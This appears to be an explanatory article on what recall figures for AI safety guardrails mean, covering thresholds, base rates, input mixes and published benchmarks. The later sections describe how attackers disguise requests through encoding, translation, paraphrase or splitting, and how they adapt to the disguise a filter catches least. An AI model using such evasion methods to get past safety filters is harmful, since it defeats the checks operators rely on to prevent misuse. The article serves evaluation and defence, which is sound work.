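# Recall figures for AI guardrails: what a stated range means and why no filter catches everything

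## What recall measures and how the threshold sets it

An AI guardrail, also called a safety classifier, is a filter that decides whether a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, is harmful. It is separate from the model that writes the answers. Companies put guardrails around chatbots, coding assistants and image generators to stop harmful requests, such as those for malware or weapons instructions. In *GuardBench*, a benchmark built from 40 datasets, Bassani and Sanchez present these filters as a complement to other measures, such as training the model itself to behave safely. They also criticize the lack of a standard test for comparing filters.

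Recall is the share of harmful items that a guardrail flags. If 100 harmful requests arrive and the guardrail flags 95 of them, its recall is 95%. Recall depends on how the filter is configured as well as on the filter itself. An operator can lower the same filter's recall from 91% to 46% by changing a single setting, without retraining anything, and may have good reasons to do so.

### From text to decision

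A guardrail model reads text and returns one or more scores. *CircleGuardBench*, a benchmark for moderation models from the company White Circle, describes Llama Guard, Meta's open guardrail, as returning probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe", and OpenAI's moderation service as returning a separate score for each of several categories of harm. The software then compares the score with a threshold. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) give the rule for a filter on a model's answers. If S(y) is the risk score of an answer y and τ is the threshold, the user receives y when S(y) ≤ τ and nothing otherwise.

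Some guardrails return a label instead of a numerical score. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model*, for instance, takes a prompt, an optional image and an optional response, and returns one safety label for the input and another for the response. Such a model still has a threshold in effect, but its builder set it through the training data and the instructions, and the user can't see it.

Qwen3Guard, an open guardrail from Alibaba, classifies text as safe, controversial or unsafe (Arora, 2025, *An Introduction to Real-Time Guardrails using Qwen3Guard*). Whoever installs it has to decide whether to flag controversial text. Flagging it raises recall, or at least can't lower it, but also raises the number of false alarms. The same model therefore has two recall figures, even if no one changes a numerical threshold.

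After the comparison, the operator can block the item, let it pass, or let it pass and record it for later review. Engineers often call the last option "flagging", but in the definition of recall an item counts as flagged whenever the guardrail raises the alarm, whatever happens next. A guardrail with 95% recall that only writes to a log therefore blocks nothing. Cloudflare's AI Gateway, which relays requests to AI models and can screen them on the way, lets customers set each category of hazard to "flag". If the screening model doesn't respond, requests in a category set this way go ahead unexamined. This keeps the product running but lets some harmful requests through. It also reduces coverage, the share of traffic that the guardrail examines, which a recall figure from a test set doesn't measure.

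Guardrails can check the request, the finished answer, or the answer as the model writes it. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, broadly divides them into input filters and output filters. An input filter reads the request before the model does, so blocking a request also avoids generating an answer. An output filter reads the answer, so it can catch problems that no input filter could reasonably be expected to catch. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* gives the example of an innocent request to an image generator that produces an indecent picture. However, the product may have to hold the answer back until the check is done. Some guardrails, such as Qwen3Guard in its streaming mode, can check the answer while the model is still writing it. An early check has less text to go on, so a filter's recall on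 half an answer won't necessarily match its recall on the whole.

Speed limits the choice of filter. Arora measured an extra 1 to 1.5 seconds with Qwen3Guard, and Cloudflare gives about half a second for an evaluation with Llama Guard 3. In tests by Kuamr and colleagues, times ranged from about 0.04 seconds for a small classifier to more than 8 seconds for general-purpose models that reason before they judge. The slow models were often among the better detectors of attacks, but nobody will ship a filter that is too slow to run on every message, even if its recall is high.

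### Four counts and the measures built on them

Every item a guardrail examines is either harmful or harmless, and the guardrail either flags it or doesn't, which gives four counts. In a hypothetical but plausible case, 100 of one million messages are harmful, and the guardrail flags 95% of the harmful messages and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
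| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

All the standard measures are ratios of cells in this table.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | flagged harmful items ÷ all harmful items | 95 ÷ 100 = 95% |
| Miss rate | unflagged harmful items ÷ all harmful items | 5 ÷ 100 = 5% |
| False-positive rate | flagged harmless items ÷ all harmless items | 9,999 ÷ 999,900 = 1% |
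| Precision | flagged harmful items ÷ all flagged items | 95 ÷ 10,094 = 0.94% |
| Prevalence | harmful items ÷ all items | 100 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.01% |

Recall also goes by the names sensitivity and true-positive rate. Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate, so 99% here.

Precision is surprisingly low. If a guardrail catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones, fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms is real. This happens even though nothing is wrong with the guardrail, because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by about ten thousand to one. The 1% of harmless messages it flags therefore far outnumber the harmful messages it catches. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

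The effect of false positives depends on how the operator handles flagged messages. If the operator blocks them all, 9,999 legitimate messages go unanswered in order to stop 95 harmful ones. If people review the flags instead, at a minute each, they spend about 168 hours on this batch and find one harmful message in every 106 they read. For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the operator would need a false-positive rate of about 0.0095%, roughly a hundredth of the original.

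Recall and miss rate use only the "harmful" column of the table, and the false-positive rate uses only the "harmless" column. Neither changes if someone pours in more harmless messages of the same sort. Precision runs across a row and mixes the two columns, so it moves with prevalence. With p for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate:

precision = r·p ÷ (r·p + f·(1 − p))

At a prevalence of 7%, the same guardrail has a precision of about 88%. A vendor who correctly measures precision on a test set full of harmful prompts will therefore report a much higher figure than the guardrail achieves on ordinary traffic.

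### What counts as one item

The table should state whether a harmful "item" is a message, a whole conversation or a user's account, because the same guardrail gets a different recall for each.

Suppose a guardrail catches 60% of harmful messages, and a harmful conversation contains five of them. If the five outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. If one alarm is enough to count the conversation as caught, the vendor can truthfully report either 60% per message or 99% per conversation. The 99% is optimistic, because a filter that fails to recognise a topic in the first message will probably fail again in the second. False alarms build up in the same way. With a false-positive rate of 1% per message, a harmless conversation of 20 messages has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, and an account that sends 500 harmless messages is almost certain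 to have one.

Message-level recall can also overstate how well a guardrail catches harmful conversations. A user may spread a harmful project over many messages, each harmless when read alone. A message-level test records no misses in such cases because no single message is harmful, even though conversation-level recall on them could be zero. A similar problem can arise within a single long message. Cloudflare's service splits long prompts and responses into smaller chunks and checks each one separately, so the guardrail may never check the two halves of a harmful request together.

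Scoring rules can also change the unit. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* covers two open guardrails that apply a written policy supplied by the user. It reports an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger one on an internal test. OpenAI tested each item against several policies at once and counted the model as correct only if its labels matched the reference labels on all of them, so one extra label on one policy makes the whole item count as wrong. The figure is useful, but it is not a recall and does not mean that the model misses more than half of all harm.

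### A miss is not yet a successful attack

A harmful request that gets past an input filter reaches a model that may still refuse it. The filter's miss rate can therefore differ widely from the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the harmful result.

Suppose 1,000 harmful requests reach a guardrail with a recall of 75%. It misses 250. If the model behind it refuses 80% of those, 50 attempts succeed, so the miss rate is 25% and the attack success rate is 5%. A better-trained model that refuses 95% of harmful requests would have the same attack success rate without a guardrail. A guardrail's recall therefore can't be calculated from the attack success rate of the whole product. Calculating the attack success rate from the recall requires measuring how often the model refuses the requests that the guardrail missed. Those may well be harder requests,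 which the model also refuses less often than usual.

It is easy to confuse a guardrail's miss rate with the overall probability that a harmful answer gets through. Kuamr and colleagues describe residual risk as the probability that the model generates harmful content and the guardrail then accepts it. But their formula is the probability that the guardrail accepts an answer *given* that the answer is harmful, which is the miss rate on outputs. If a model produces harmful answers to 2% of attacks and the guardrail misses a quarter of those answers, the formula gives 25%, while the probability they describe is 0.5%.

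Some tests target the whole product from the start. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and the launch article separately discusses whether a refusal came from the API, the interface through which customers reach the model, or from the model itself. Only that kind of breakdown gives any idea of what the filter contributed. It is also relevant to Arora's doubt about whether guardrails are worth the delay they add, now that modern models have robust safety training of their own. A recall figure can't settle that question, but comparing how many attacks succeed against the product with and without the guardrail could.

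### Moving the threshold

A simple model shows how the threshold sets recall. Suppose the scores of harmless messages follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of harmful messages follow a bell curve of the same width with mean 3. The two centres are three standard deviations apart. That is a decent filter, but the upper tail of the harmless curve runs into the lower tail of the harmful one. (This overlap limits any filter, and disguising harmful requests makes it worse by pushing the harmful curve to the left.)

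The operator picks a threshold t and flags everything above it. The false-positive rate is the area under the harmless curve to the right of t. Recall is the area under the harmful curve to the right of t, which equals Φ(3 − t), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For example, to get a false-positive rate of 1%, the operator sets t at 2.33, because 1% of a standard bell curve lies above that point. Recall is then Φ(0.67), or 75%.

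The rows below apply this one filter, at different thresholds, to the earlier million messages with 100 harmful ones among them.

| Threshold t | False-positive rate | Recall | False alarms per million messages | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 25% | 99% | about 250,000 | 0.04% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 91% | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 75% | about 10,000 | 0.7% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 46% | about 1,000 | 4% |
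| 3.72 | 0.01% | 24% | about 100 | 19% |

A company could honestly cite any of these recall figures when asked how much harm its filter catches. Two companies that advertise 91% and 46% might be selling the same software. A recall figure is therefore incomplete without its false-positive rate. In the extreme case it is worthless, because a program that flags every message has a recall of 100%.

To reach 95% recall at a 1% false-positive rate in this model, as in the base-rate example, the two centres would have to be almost four standard deviations apart (2.33 + 1.64 = 3.97). Real scores don't follow bell curves of equal width, so the table is unsuitable for predicting how an actual product behaves. The direction of the trade-off is the same for any score and any threshold, though, because raising the threshold can only remove flags, from harmful and harmless items alike.

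Even someone who cares only about missed harms needs the false-positive rate, to know whether the filter is practical to run at the setting that produced the recall. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, an evaluation of 14 guardrails on 79,331 samples, treats recall as the critical measure for safety because a missed harm is worse than a false alarm. That premise is fair for a single message. It is much less clear for a whole product, where one missed harm is weighed against perhaps several thousand false alarms, and where an operator with angry customers may loosen the filter or switch it off.

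Two guardrails with similar F1 scores can have very different false-positive rates. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are. Mozilla.ai, which publishes software for running different guardrails through a common interface, reports test results for each. Its page *qwen3 guard* gives that model an F1 score of 0.80 on OpenAI's moderation dataset, and *wild guard* gives WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, 0.82. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming words in them, Qwen3Guard's false-positive rate is 12.8% and WildGuard's is 1.2%, roughly a tenfold difference. If the test used all 250 of XSTest's harmless prompts, that is 32 false alarms against 3. The F1 scores and false-positive rates come from different datasets, so they don't show a single trade-off. Prompts written to provoke false alarms will also overstate the rate on ordinary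 traffic.

### One comparison of working guardrails

In 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, partnered with NVIDIA to run the broadest recent guardrail benchmark that reports both errors. Each guardrail classified the same 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. WildGuardTest supplied 1,699 prompts, some synthetic and some written by people. ToxicChat supplied 5,083 real prompts from the public demo of a chatbot named Vicuna, about 7% of them toxic. XSTest supplied the remaining 450, of which 250 were safe and 200 unsafe. The benchmark included specialist guardrails from Meta, Alibaba, Google, IBM, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Allen Institute; OpenAI's moderation service; and two general-purpose OpenAI models given a short instruction to act as classifiers.

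Artificial Analysis plots recall against specificity for each guardrail, and the results show the expected trade-off. Some models catch more unsafe prompts but also block more safe ones, while others block fewer safe prompts but miss more unsafe ones. The company names no overall winner. It recommends favouring specificity for consumer chat and creative tools, and recall for clinical tools and child-safety systems.

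The benchmark reduces every model's output to "safe" or "unsafe", so each configuration appears on the plot as a single point for one setting. The imaginary filter above would look like two different products if it were run at two thresholds, a "restrictive" one at t = 1.64 and a "permissive" one at t = 2.33. When two real guardrails sit at different points, readers often can't tell from the plot alone whether one is a better classifier or just has a different threshold. The exception is when one guardrail beats the other on both axes, which shows that it is better at least at the settings tested.

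The headline number is F1, averaged over the three datasets with equal weight. Because F1 includes precision, it depends on how common unsafe prompts are. A guardrail with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate in every setting would score about 0.97 on XSTest, where 44% of the prompts are unsafe, about 0.91 on ToxicChat, and 0.02 on the million messages of the base-rate example. Equal weighting also means that one XSTest prompt counts for as much as eleven ToxicChat prompts. The run covered only prompts, so it gives no recall for output filtering, although several of the models can also judge responses.

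NVIDIA was the partner in the project, and four lines of its own guardrails were among those tested. Artificial Analysis says that it conducted the analysis independently, and it published the prompt and configuration for every model, which makes the work easier to check than most. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reported in December that Artificial Analysis's later safety index incorporates a risk taxonomy written by NVIDIA and Microsoft. These ties are a reason to want a rerun by someone with no partner in the field, on prompts that resemble the traffic of the product in question, but they are not evidence that the results favour NVIDIA. Artificial Analysis tells buyers in high-stakes settings that recall on the harms specific to their domain matters more than an aggregate F1.

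## How recall changes with the mix of inputs

A guardrail's overall recall depends on the mix of harmful requests it receives, even at a fixed threshold, because it catches some kinds more often than others. An input group is a set of harmful items that share a trait, such as topic, language, length or form of disguise.

### Overall recall as a weighted average

Suppose group i makes up a share wᵢ of the harmful items, and the guardrail flags a share rᵢ of that group. Then

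overall recall = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The shares w are shares of the harmful items only, and they add up to 1.

A hypothetical guardrail catches 97% of plainly worded harmful requests, 88% of paraphrased ones, 75% of those in another language and 40% of those written in a code that the model behind the filter can still read. Two teams test it with different mixes of these requests.

| Input group | Recall | Share in mix A | Contribution to A | Share in mix B | Contribution to B |
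|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97% | 80% | 77.6 | 10% | 9.7 |
| Paraphrased | 88% | 10% | 8.8 | 20% | 17.6 |
| Another language | 75% | 8% | 6.0 | 20% | 15.0 |
| Encoded | 40% | 2% | 0.8 | 50% | 20.0 |
| Overall | | 100% | 93.2% | 100% | 62.3% |

One team reports 93.2% and the other 62.3%. They tested the same filter at the same threshold, and both did the arithmetic correctly.

Overall recall can fall anywhere from 40% to 97%, depending on the mix. If the test contains only plain and encoded requests, and s is the share that are plain, overall recall is 40% + 57% × s. A tester could therefore get 90% by making about 88% of the requests plain, or 50% by making about 18% of them plain, without falsifying any results.

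Different mixes can also reverse the order of two products. Suppose a rival guardrail catches 98%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the same four groups, and so beats the first in every one. If its vendor tests it on mix B, it scores 68.8%, and a buyer who compares the published scores will choose the worse filter, which scored 93.2%. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. To avoid it, the buyer can run both filters on the same items, or ask for the recall in each group and reweight the groups to match the traffic they expect. Reweighting only works if the "paraphrased" requests in the test resemble those in the product, which is often doubtful.

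Worst-group recall is the lowest recall among the groups tested, 40% in this example. It doesn't move with the mix, which makes it the more useful number wherever attackers can choose the group that their requests fall into. It does depend on the list of groups. If the tester drops encoded requests from the test, worst-group recall rises to 75% with no change to the filter, and if the tester cuts the data into many tiny groups, one of them will look terrible by bad luck. Like any recall, it also needs a false-positive rate beside it. (The false-positive rate is a weighted average too, over groups of harmless messages.)

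### Public prompts and new ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten freely available guardrails on 1,445 English prompts. About 1,300 came from public datasets and included blunt harmful requests, ordinary harmless questions, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training. The other 145 were new, and most presented a harmful aim as a matter of business, research or customer service.

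Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model overall, got 91.0% of the public prompts right but only 33.8% of the new ones, a fall of 57.2 percentage points. The other eight models also did worse on the new prompts. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest fall, 6.5 points, but it started lower, going from 56.2% to 49.7%.

These figures are accuracies, the share of all prompts, harmful and harmless, that a model classified correctly, but they allow a rough estimate of recall. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 were harmful. An accuracy of 33.8% means 49 correct answers, and at most ten of those can be harmless prompts, so Qwen3Guard caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones, a recall of 29% to 36%. Its recall on all 935 harmful prompts was 82.0%, so its recall on the public ones was about 90%. Recall therefore fell by between 53 and 62 points, and the published 57.2 is a fair description of that fall.

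The published accuracy gap for Llama Guard 3 8B comes mostly from the mix of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, against 7% of the new ones, and this model lets most prompts through. It passed 97.3% of the harmless prompts and caught 21.8% of the harmful ones. If it had caught exactly 21.8% of the harmful prompts in both sets, its accuracy would still have been about 51% on the public prompts and 27% on the new ones. The mix therefore accounts for roughly 24 points of the 26.2-point gap, so the table of gaps can't be read as a ranking of how well the guardrails cope with new attacks.

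One possible explanation for Qwen3Guard's fall is contamination, meaning that the model was trained on the public test prompts or close copies of them. Young raises this possibility but says the study can't prove it, and that a change in the kind of prompt, or overfitting to one style of prompt, could produce the same gap. That caution is right because the new prompts also differ from the public ones in wording and subject.

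The errors by category, pooled over all the models, aren't clear evidence of memorisation either. Guardrails misclassified 96.8% of the prompts with a business framing and 9% to 28% of those in the JailbreakBench categories, which come from a well-known public benchmark. But they also misclassified 57% of a collection of real jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023, which had been public for years. A cleaner test would use new prompts written in JailbreakBench's blunt style. If Qwen3Guard still caught 90% of those, memorised prompts couldn't be the main cause.

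Some of the gap probably reflects disagreement about what counts as harmful. One example prompt asks how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign, and another presses for a refund outside the return period. The annotators agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but a guardrail that allows the refund request hasn't obviously missed a harm. The new prompts also came from the study itself, and Young acknowledges a possible bias towards attack styles expected to succeed.

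### Subject matter

One filter's recall can vary by more than 70 points with subject alone. For *GuardSet-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected over 150 published policies, including platform rules, guidance from bar associations and the EU AI Act, and extracted more than 1,000 specific rules. They had language models with little or no safety training write examples that break each rule, then made harmless counterparts on the same subjects. They tested 19 guardrails on the resulting dataset, which has more than 100,000 items in eight domains, some of them subdivided. The table gives the highest and lowest recall for five of the guardrails.

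| Guardrail | Highest recall | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 90% (EU data protection law) | 50% (code generation) |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 90% (cybersecurity) | 55% (code generation) |
| LLM Guard, running GPT-4o | 90% (cybersecurity) | 33% (code generation) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% (cybersecurity) | 3% (EU data protection law) |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 70% (cybersecurity) | 8% (code generation) |

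Four of the five guardrails do best on cybersecurity, and three of those four do worst on code generation, although the two categories sound similar. The cybersecurity items concern threats such as malware and phishing. The code-generation items concern insecure programming patterns and biased implementations, and a request for insecure code can look much like any other request for code.

Llama Guard 4's 3% recall may reflect a difference in definitions rather than a malfunction. Meta trained the model on its own list of hazards, but Kang and colleagues scored it against European privacy rules. A recall figure always depends on the definition of harm used in the test. The 3% still matters to an operator who has to comply with the European rules.

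Differences are just as large within a single domain. On examples based on Instagram's rules, the average F1 score across all the guardrails was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Newer versions also don't improve evenly across categories. Between the first and fourth versions of Llama Guard, average F1 on the Instagram examples rose from 0.294 to 0.605, and the misinformation score rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But the hate speech score peaked at 0.777 in the third version and fell to 0.734 in the fourth. An operator whose traffic is mostly hate speech could lose recall by upgrading to a model with a much better average.

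Guardrails' scores also vary with the format of an item. In the code domain, 12 of the 14 guardrails with usable scores did better on conversations than on single statements or instructions, and in cybersecurity 13 did. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the extra context in conversations.

Llama Guard 3 1B has the most even recall of any guardrail with a respectable score, between 44% and 53% in every domain. But the dataset is balanced between safe and unsafe items, and the model's precision, calculated from its F1 and recall, is about 50% throughout. It therefore flags safe and unsafe items at about the same rate, as random guessing would. A filter's recall can vary little between groups because it handles all of them well or because it can't tell harmful items from harmless ones in any of them.

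All of these items are machine-written, and Kang and colleagues note that most of the policies come from Western institutions and global platforms. The differences between domains are so large that they are probably real, but the exact percentages are specific to this dataset.

### Specialist biology

In August 2026 the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, an open guardrail that applies a policy written in plain language. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes it as matching models up to seven times its size on text safety. A few days later, Latch's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reported that, on biology tasks, Shieldstral tended to rate legitimate research as more dangerous than real threats.

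The Latch piece is a company blog post. Latch sells biosecurity benchmarks, audits and adversarial testing to AI developers, so it stands to gain if existing filters look inadequate. However, the post describes its method in some detail, including the exact policy Latch gave the two guardrails that accept one.

The company took 40 routine research tasks and 33 "red-team" tasks, whose plain text conceals a biosecurity risk, from the benchmark *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026). It pasted each task's data files, some of them genetic sequences, into the text. It then ran six open guardrails three times on each task and took the majority verdict.

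Llama Guard 4 had the highest recall, 76%, but it also flagged 22 of the 40 legitimate tasks (55%). OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught 8 of the 33 threats (24%) and flagged 11 of the 40 legitimate tasks (28%), so it was slightly more likely to flag harmless work than a threat. NVIDIA's Nemotron caught 9% of the threats. Shieldstral returns a score and lets the user set the threshold, but no threshold made it work well. Even at the most aggressive threshold that Latch tried, it caught 24% of the threats and refused more than half of the routine work. Shieldstral has a 41% chance of scoring a random threat higher than a random routine task, compared with 50% for guessing, so in the bell-curve picture the harmful curve sits to the left of the harmless one.

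The guardrails seemed to react to vocabulary. The routine tasks they refused most often contained the name of a well-known disease or hazard. Llama Guard 4 applied its weapons category, which covers biological weapons, 34 times to legitimate research and 3 times to threats. It labelled most of the threats it caught as abuse of a code interpreter. Its 76% recall might therefore fall sharply on the same threats without scripts or data files attached.

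This input group is close to the hardest anyone could assemble for a text filter. The result doesn't measure how often these guardrails catch someone who openly asks for help with a biological weapon, and Latch acknowledges that some of the models weren't trained for these tasks. There are only 33 threats, so each one changes recall by three percentage points. The post also gives Nemotron's overall accuracy as roughly 28%, which doesn't match its report that Nemotron caught 9% of threats and accepted 88% of routine work. Those rates would give an overall accuracy of about 52%.

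Mistral's claim and Latch's finding can both be true. If tasks of this kind make up 1% of the harmful items in a general benchmark, raising recall on them from 9% to 76% raises overall recall by less than 0.7 points. A developer who tunes a filter for overall recall therefore has almost no reason to work on these tasks, even though a single miss could matter far more here than in most other groups.

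### Text around the request

Many products find documents relevant to a user's question and add them to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A guardrail that checks the whole prompt also checks these documents. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how they affect the guardrail's verdicts.

One study took 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks and attached to each the five Wikipedia passages that a search engine ranked highest for it. The guardrails were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which were instructed to classify. The passages didn't change the harmful request, so a robust filter should have given the same verdict with and without them.

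On average, the verdict flipped in 10.9% of cases. Of the flips, 72% changed a correct verdict to a wrong one, and the miss rate rose by 7.3 points on average. Because every query was harmful, the change in recall is the percentage of cases where a flip corrected a miss minus the percentage where a flip created one. The effect varied widely between models. For Llama Guard 4, the verdict flipped in 24% of cases and about 90% of those flips were for the worse, so recall fell by about 19 points.

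Guardrails that judged the model's answers flipped their verdicts in 8.4% of cases. Those answers had no reference labels, so She and colleagues checked 150 of the flips by hand and found that 64% had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Good performance on requests didn't predict good performance on answers. For example, Llama Guard 4 was the least stable of the three Llama Guards on requests but the most stable on answers.

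Length doesn't seem to be the main cause. A single passage produced most of the flips, and further passages added few. Irrelevant passages drawn at random caused somewhat fewer flips in several models but more in Llama Guard 4. The direction of the flips is a better clue to the cause. When She and colleagues repeated the test on 1,569 harmless queries of a kind that often triggers false alarms, about 14% of the input verdicts flipped, but only a third of those flips made a correct verdict wrong. Encyclopedia text pushes the verdict towards "safe" for harmful and harmless requests alike. The effect resembles a higher threshold that the operator didn't choose, with fewer false alarms and more misses.

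Two remedies helped only a little. Letting the larger gpt-oss model reason for longer lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 points on answers. Telling the guardrails to ignore the retrieved documents reduced flips in several cases, but for four of the five input guardrails it raised the share of flips that were for the worse. An operator could instead show the input guardrail only the user's own words, which would keep working conditions closer to test conditions, but someone would then have to check the documents separately.

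If a product attaches documents to every request, all of its traffic falls into a group that most benchmarks leave out. Recall measured on prompts without documents then has a weight of zero in the product's weighted average.

### Filters that age

The mix also changes over time as attackers pick up new tricks and drop old ones. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

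Most of the jailbreaks in the dataset come from a website where users posted and voted on templates. The researchers drew ten a day, giving more weight to templates with many votes or a sudden rise in votes, and combined them with harmful requests. The experiment therefore closely simulates shifting weights. A frozen detector's recall on any one template stays roughly constant, while the popularity of the templates changes and new ones appear that were absent from its training data.

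Weekly retraining restored nearly all of the lost recall. With the false-positive rate fixed at 0.1%, the frozen detector had a recall of 95.8% over the whole period. A detector retrained every week on human labels reached 99.7%, and so did one retrained every week on its own verdicts, treated as correct. Retraining on its own verdicts worked because jailbreak styles changed slowly in 2023. The previous week's detector still caught most of the current week's attacks, and retraining on those helped it catch the following week's.

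Retraining a detector on its own verdicts works only if the detector starts with few enough mistakes, because the retraining reinforces them. When Piet and colleagues gave the detector only one week of human labels instead of a month, weekly retraining on its own verdicts gave a recall of 97.5% at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly below the 98.0% of a detector that they never retrained. With human labels every week, recall would have been 99.8%.

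The retrained detector also missed most attacks from two types of automatically generated jailbreak that weren't in its training data. It caught 10% of one type and 14% of the other, counting only the prompts that drew a harmful answer from the model. Recall for essentially the same detector can therefore be 99.7% or 10%, depending on whether the attacks resemble anything in its training data.

For such cases, Piet and colleagues built a second detector that replaces the harmful request in a suspected jailbreak with other harmful requests and checks whether the model answers those too. It caught 51% of one unfamiliar type and 79% of the other. On the main dataset it did worse than the retrained detector, with a recall of 95.9% on successful jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate. It also takes far more computation, since each suspicious prompt requires ten more queries to a model. The researchers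 suggest using it mainly to alert human analysts to new threats.

These rates of decay are from 2023, and the jailbreaks were reusable templates in a single message. The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. If attackers know about the detector and try to evade it, there is little reason to expect the drift to stay slow.

### Hard examples and ordinary traffic

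OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results for one model on two very different distributions of inputs. The results are scores for the model's answers, not for a filter, so they don't measure a guardrail's recall, but the contrast between them shows how much the choice of inputs can matter.

OpenAI built one benchmark from difficult conversations in its production data, focusing on cases where its existing models weren't yet giving ideal answers. It warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. It also ran the benchmark without the system-level safeguards used in the product. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the family, gave an acceptable answer in 94.8% of conversations about sexual content and 70.8% of those about gore.

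The other distribution approximates ordinary use. OpenAI sampled past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, from users who allow their data to be used to improve models. It had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last answer in each and labelled the results automatically. It forecast, for example, that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. When it simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way, the forecast typically differed from GPT-5.5's actual behaviour by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors in the rarest categories.

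For sexual content, the failure rate is 5.2% on the hard benchmark and 0.07% in the simulation, a more than seventyfold difference. The benchmark's difficulty explains only part of this gap. Every conversation in its sexual content category gives the model an opportunity to fail, while most ordinary turns have nothing to do with sexual content. The simulated rate is a share of all turns, so it depends on both how often risky turns occur and how often the model fails on them.

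A new model can look better than the old one on one distribution and worse on the other. On the benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol did marginally better than GPT-5.5 on sexual content, at 94.8% against 94.4%, but the simulation predicts 40% more violations in that category, from 0.05% of turns to 0.07%. On gore, the benchmark score dropped from 80.0% to 70.8%, while the simulation showed no significant change in any category except sexual content and mental health. The benchmark difference on sexual content is small enough to be noise, and OpenAI used a lenient significance test for the simulation, without correcting for the number of categories. Even so, someone who had only the benchmark would have worried about gore rather than sexual content.

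## How disguise and repeated attempts change recall

People who want a harmful answer can send requests that a test designer didn't anticipate, and if a filter blocks them, they can reword the request or try again. Guardrail tests vary widely in how much of this they allow, and measured recall is usually lower in tests that give the attacker more freedom.

### Three test conditions

In a plain test, the harmful requests are openly worded. The machine-written rule violations in GuardSet-X are roughly of this kind.

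In a fixed disguised test, testers obfuscate a set of harmful requests and run the same set against every filter. Obfuscating a request means rewording or re-encoding it so that it keeps its meaning but a filter is less likely to recognise it. The broad methods are fictional framing, paraphrase, translation, encoding, and splitting a request into parts or spreading it over several messages.

In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the filter handled one attempt and adjusts the next. The attacker can be a program or a person, like the red-teamers who attacked Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters around its models.

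Recall usually falls from the plain test to the fixed disguised test because the disguise removes words and patterns that the filter relies on. The model behind the filter is often larger and can still work out what the user wants. Recall usually falls again in the adaptive test because a fixed test averages over disguises, while an adaptive attacker can drop the ones that fail. An attacker who finds the disguise the filter catches least often and keeps using it faces the worst-group recall instead of the average.

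An adaptive attacker can also replay everything in the fixed set, so with enough time it must do at least as well as the fixed set does. But real adaptive tests have limited time and often use one program that tries only one family of disguises, so they can miss a weakness that a good fixed set would have found. The recall in an adaptive test is therefore an upper limit on worst-case recall, and a lazy or unskilled attacker makes the filter look better than it is. Fixed sets are easier to repeat and allow a fairer comparison between filters, but they are a poor measure of how well a filter catches someone working specifically against it.

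Filters that look for signs of an attack instead of harmful subjects can have higher recall on disguised requests than on plain ones. A filter trained to recognise jailbreaks may flag a request because of its disguise but let the same request through in plain words.

### Disguise as a shift of scores

In the two-curve model, the centres of the harmless and harmful scores are three standard deviations apart. Suppose a disguise lowers every harmful score by one standard deviation, so that the centres are two apart. The harmless scores don't change, so the operator sees the same false-positive rate and has no reason to change the threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, recall falls from 75% to 37%, or Φ(2 − 2.33).

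| False-positive rate | Recall, plain requests | Recall, disguised requests | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99% | 91% | 8 |
| 5% | 91% | 64% | 27 |
| 1% | 75% | 37% | 38 |
| 0.1% | 46% | 14% | 32 |
| 0.01% | 24% | 4% | 20 |

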